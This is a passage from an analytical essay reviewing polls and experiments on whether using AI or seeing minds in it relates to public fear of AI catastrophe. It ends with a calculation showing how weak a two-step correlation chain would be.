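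| Expected negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US as a whole | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were far less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. If the three groups are coded as 0, 1 and 2, the correlation between use and expecting a negative impact on the US is about −.18, somewhat stronger than the −.11 between exposure and perceived risk in the AIMS supplement. But the groups gave almost identical answers on jobs and privacy. Heavy users seem to see more benefits to weigh against the harms, without dismissing every harm. They could be much less worried than non-users about extinction, as they are about education, or just as worried, as they are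 about privacy.

Age doesn't explain why heavy users are more optimistic. Adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to be heavy users (37% against 21%), but they were more likely to expect a negative impact on the US (47% against 30%). Pew Research Center (2026) likewise describes younger adults as deeply sceptical of AI. The difference in outlook would probably be larger between heavy users and non-users of the same age.

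Other polls show gaps of very different sizes, depending on the question:

- Gallup asked people to choose between seeing AI as just another technological advancement and seeing it as a novel threat. The first answer drew 71% of daily users of generative AI and 35% of people who never use it.
- In YouGov's June 2025 survey of 1,112 adults, 27% of weekly users expected AI to affect society negatively, compared with 47% of everyone. That implies about 56% among people who used it less than weekly.
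- In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. The figure for people who don't use it daily works out to about 51%.

Gallup's respondents had to pick one description, so a daily user who saw some danger in AI but more promise would count as optimistic. The same person could tell Rutgers that they were worried. The gap between users and non-users nearly vanishes when people report worry alone, so the large gaps elsewhere may mostly reflect differences in how hopeful people are about AI.

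Some polls can't show whether frequent users, or people who see minds in AI, fear catastrophe more. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The published summary has no figure on extinction and doesn't compare users with non-users. People may want AI to slow down because of jobs, schools or electricity bills rather than fear of catastrophe. The academic survey in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked about eight specific concerns, from fake election recordings to robots caring for the elderly. The published results for the highest- and lowest-ranked concerns are about everyday harms.

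The ATAI, a short measure of attitudes to AI, does include a statement about extinction, but psychologists usually report it as part of a combined score. The ATAI's fear scale averages agreement with three statements: that the person fears AI, that AI will destroy humankind and that it will cause many job losses. According to *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, people who score higher on this scale are less willing to use AI products. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* gives the scale a Cronbach's alpha of .77, which implies an average correlation of about .53 between the statements. With a correlation of that size, the statement about destroying humankind could easily relate to use differently from the other two. Researchers who have used the ATAI could find out whether it does by reporting results for each statement separately.

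None of these surveys shows that using AI makes people less afraid of it, because people who dislike or fear AI have a good reason not to use it. Annenberg could test this, since 1,241 of its respondents also took part in the February and March wave. Their answers on use in the two waves correlated at .66, so many of them must have changed how much they used AI in those four months. If people who took it up became more optimistic than people who didn't, use would be the likelier cause. Annenberg has published only the average change in outlook across everyone, which was indistinguishable from zero.

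### Robots that disobey and characters that feel

Experiments on the second claim began with robots, before ChatGPT. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed US participants a video of robots performing tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to what makes humans distinctive. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

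Autonomy also raised perceived threat in the later Corion experiments, but it never raised support for bans in them. One possible reason is that Złotowski and colleagues' robots could refuse orders, whereas Corion only went off to read about the wind. The robot experiment may have measured the effect of disobedience more than the effect of having a mind. Disobedience is arguably more relevant to fear of catastrophe, since an AI that people can always stop is much less dangerous, whether or not it has a mind.

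In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) studied machines that seem to feel. The uncanny valley is the idea that people find things eerie when they look almost but not quite human, and the researchers suspected that an almost human mind could have the same effect. They had 92 people watch two digital characters hold an emotional, empathic conversation in virtual reality. Everyone saw the same recording, but the researchers varied whether participants believed that humans or a computer controlled the characters, and whether they believed the characters were following a script or acting for themselves. People found the scene eeriest when they believed the characters were autonomous AIs.

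Every version used the same recording, so the characters' looks can't explain the difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because only about 23 people saw each version, assuming equal groups. The experiment also combined feeling with autonomy, so it can't show which one disturbed people.

Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) separated the ability to feel from the ability to plan in four online experiments with written descriptions of a new generation of robots. Participants found a robot with feelings eerier than one that could plan and control itself, and the planning robot eerier than one that was just a tool. The difference shrank when the researchers described the robot as working in nursing, perhaps because people expect a nurse to have feelings.

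In this research on eeriness, experience disturbed people more than agency did, whereas in the Corion experiments autonomy raised perceived threat more consistently than sentience. Both results can hold if eeriness and perceived threat are different reactions. A machine that claims to be sad may unsettle people who don't think it will hurt anyone, and one that picks its own goals could be dangerous without being creepy. Catastrophic concern is presumably closer to perceived threat, so the findings on eeriness are poor evidence that people who see feelings in chatbots will fear extinction.

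These studies all measured reactions to descriptions and videos, and none included a question about extinction. In work on language models, Colombatto and colleagues separated seeing intelligence from seeing experience, but they related these to trust in ChatGPT's advice, not to fear. No known study reports how seeing agency in a language model, as distinct from experience, relates to fear that AI will end humanity, though researchers could check this with the AIMS data.

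### Friends, teachers and thieves

People can also think of AI as human-like without rating its mental capacities. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their answer. They recruited people through Prolific in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024 and checked the samples against the population. After removing answers that resembled ChatGPT's, they had nearly 12,000 metaphors, most of which they sorted into 20 groups. The most common were a tool, a brain and a search engine, at about 10% each. Rarer ones included a friend (2%), a god (1%) and a thief (0.5%, or 57 people).

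The researchers measured anthropomorphism by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a metaphor better than "it". "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher", so a person who compared AI to a teacher counted as anthropomorphizing it. To measure warmth, the researchers used a program that compared the meaning of each metaphor with lists of warm and cold words. This method works better on average than for single metaphors; for example, it scored "shoddy thief" as warm.

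Over the period, anthropomorphism rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so the share of human-like metaphors grew by about a third. People increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. The correlation between anthropomorphism and time was .80, which is so high partly because, like the correlations in the Harvard study, it was calculated from averages, in this case 12 monthly ones.

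By contrast, the AIMS mind ratings fell between spring 2023 and late 2024. Both results can be right, because people who compare AI to an assistant may be describing what it does for them without believing that it thinks or feels. As more people used chatbots to draft letters and explain homework, "assistant" and "teacher" became natural descriptions. If so, the metaphors reflect AI's more human-like role and are weak evidence that people saw more of a mind in it.

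Human-like metaphors were mostly friendly, but across individual answers anthropomorphism correlated with warmth at only .17, so many human-like images were not especially warm. The thief, also a human-like metaphor, was the only one of the 20 groups to score as cold on average. People who chose it complained of plagiarism and lost jobs. Animals could be both friendly and menacing in the same answer, as when one person called AI a tame wolf, "really cool but has potential to be dangerous".

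Cheng and colleagues predicted people's trust in AI, and willingness to adopt it, from demographic traits, AI use, the 20 metaphors and the scores for anthropomorphism, warmth and competence. Together these explained 21% of the variation in trust, compared with 12% for demographic traits and use alone. Use was the strongest predictor, followed by warmth and competence. However, the researchers measured use by asking which of eight AI products people had heard of or used, which is a poor measure of how often they used any of them. Anthropomorphism was associated with slightly more trust, and comparing AI to a thief with clearly less.

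The relation also differed between groups. Women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors than men and trusted AI less, while non-white participants used more of them than white participants and trusted it more. Knowing that a person thinks of AI as human-like is therefore not enough to tell whether they trust it. Cheng and colleagues did not ask about extinction, but distrust and perceived risk went together in the AIMS supplement, so it is probably not enough to tell whether they fear AI either. A survey that recorded whether people pictured a friend or a thief might predict fear better than one that measured only how much of a mind they think AI has.

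### Two weak links make a very weak chain

The two claims are sometimes joined into one story, in which using chatbots leads people to see minds in them and seeing minds leads people to fear catastrophe. Suppose that both steps are real, that each correlation is .20 and that nothing else connects use with concern. Someone whose use is one standard deviation above average will then be .20 standard deviations above average in mind attribution. A fifth of that carries over to concern, so the correlation between use and concern is the product of the two:

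.20 × .20 = .04

If use and concern both follow a bell curve, 51.3% of the people in the half of the public that uses AI more would also be in the half that worries more, compared with 50% if use and concern were unrelated. That difference would be too small for people to notice among those they know. The figure depends on the strength and direction of each step between use and concern.

| Use and mind attribution | Mind attribution and concern | Use and concern |
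|---|---|---|
| .20 | .20 | .04 |
| .20 | −.20 | −.04 |
| .39 | .20 | .08 |
| .50 | .50 | .25 |

The .20 for the first step is roughly what the American surveys of ChatGPT imply, and .39 is the estimate for companion apps. The positive values for the second step are assumptions. The only published correlation for that step, from the AIMS supplement, is negative, so the second row would be the most realistic in direction. Even with the unusually strong links in the last row, use would predict concern poorly.

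Other things also connect use with attitudes to AI, such as liking it or finding it useful. Suppose that catastrophic concern correlated with use at −.18, as pessimism about AI's impact on the US did in the Annenberg survey, and that both steps were still .20. The route through seeing minds would then contribute about +.05, and everything else about −.23. Using chatbots could make people slightly more afraid by leading them to see minds, even if frequent users remained less afraid than everyone else. A poll showing whether frequent users are more or less afraid would therefore neither confirm nor disprove the two-step story. Even if they were more afraid, they might simply have read more about the risks.

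Testing the whole chain by correlating use with concern would also take a very large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .04, researchers would need about 4,900 people in an unweighted sample, or about 8,000 in one weighted as heavily as YouGov's. The larger figure is more than seven times the size of the survey YouGov ran in spring 2026. Each step is much easier to test separately. If belief in AI consciousness and concern about extinction correlate at .20, the answers YouGov has already collected would show it clearly.
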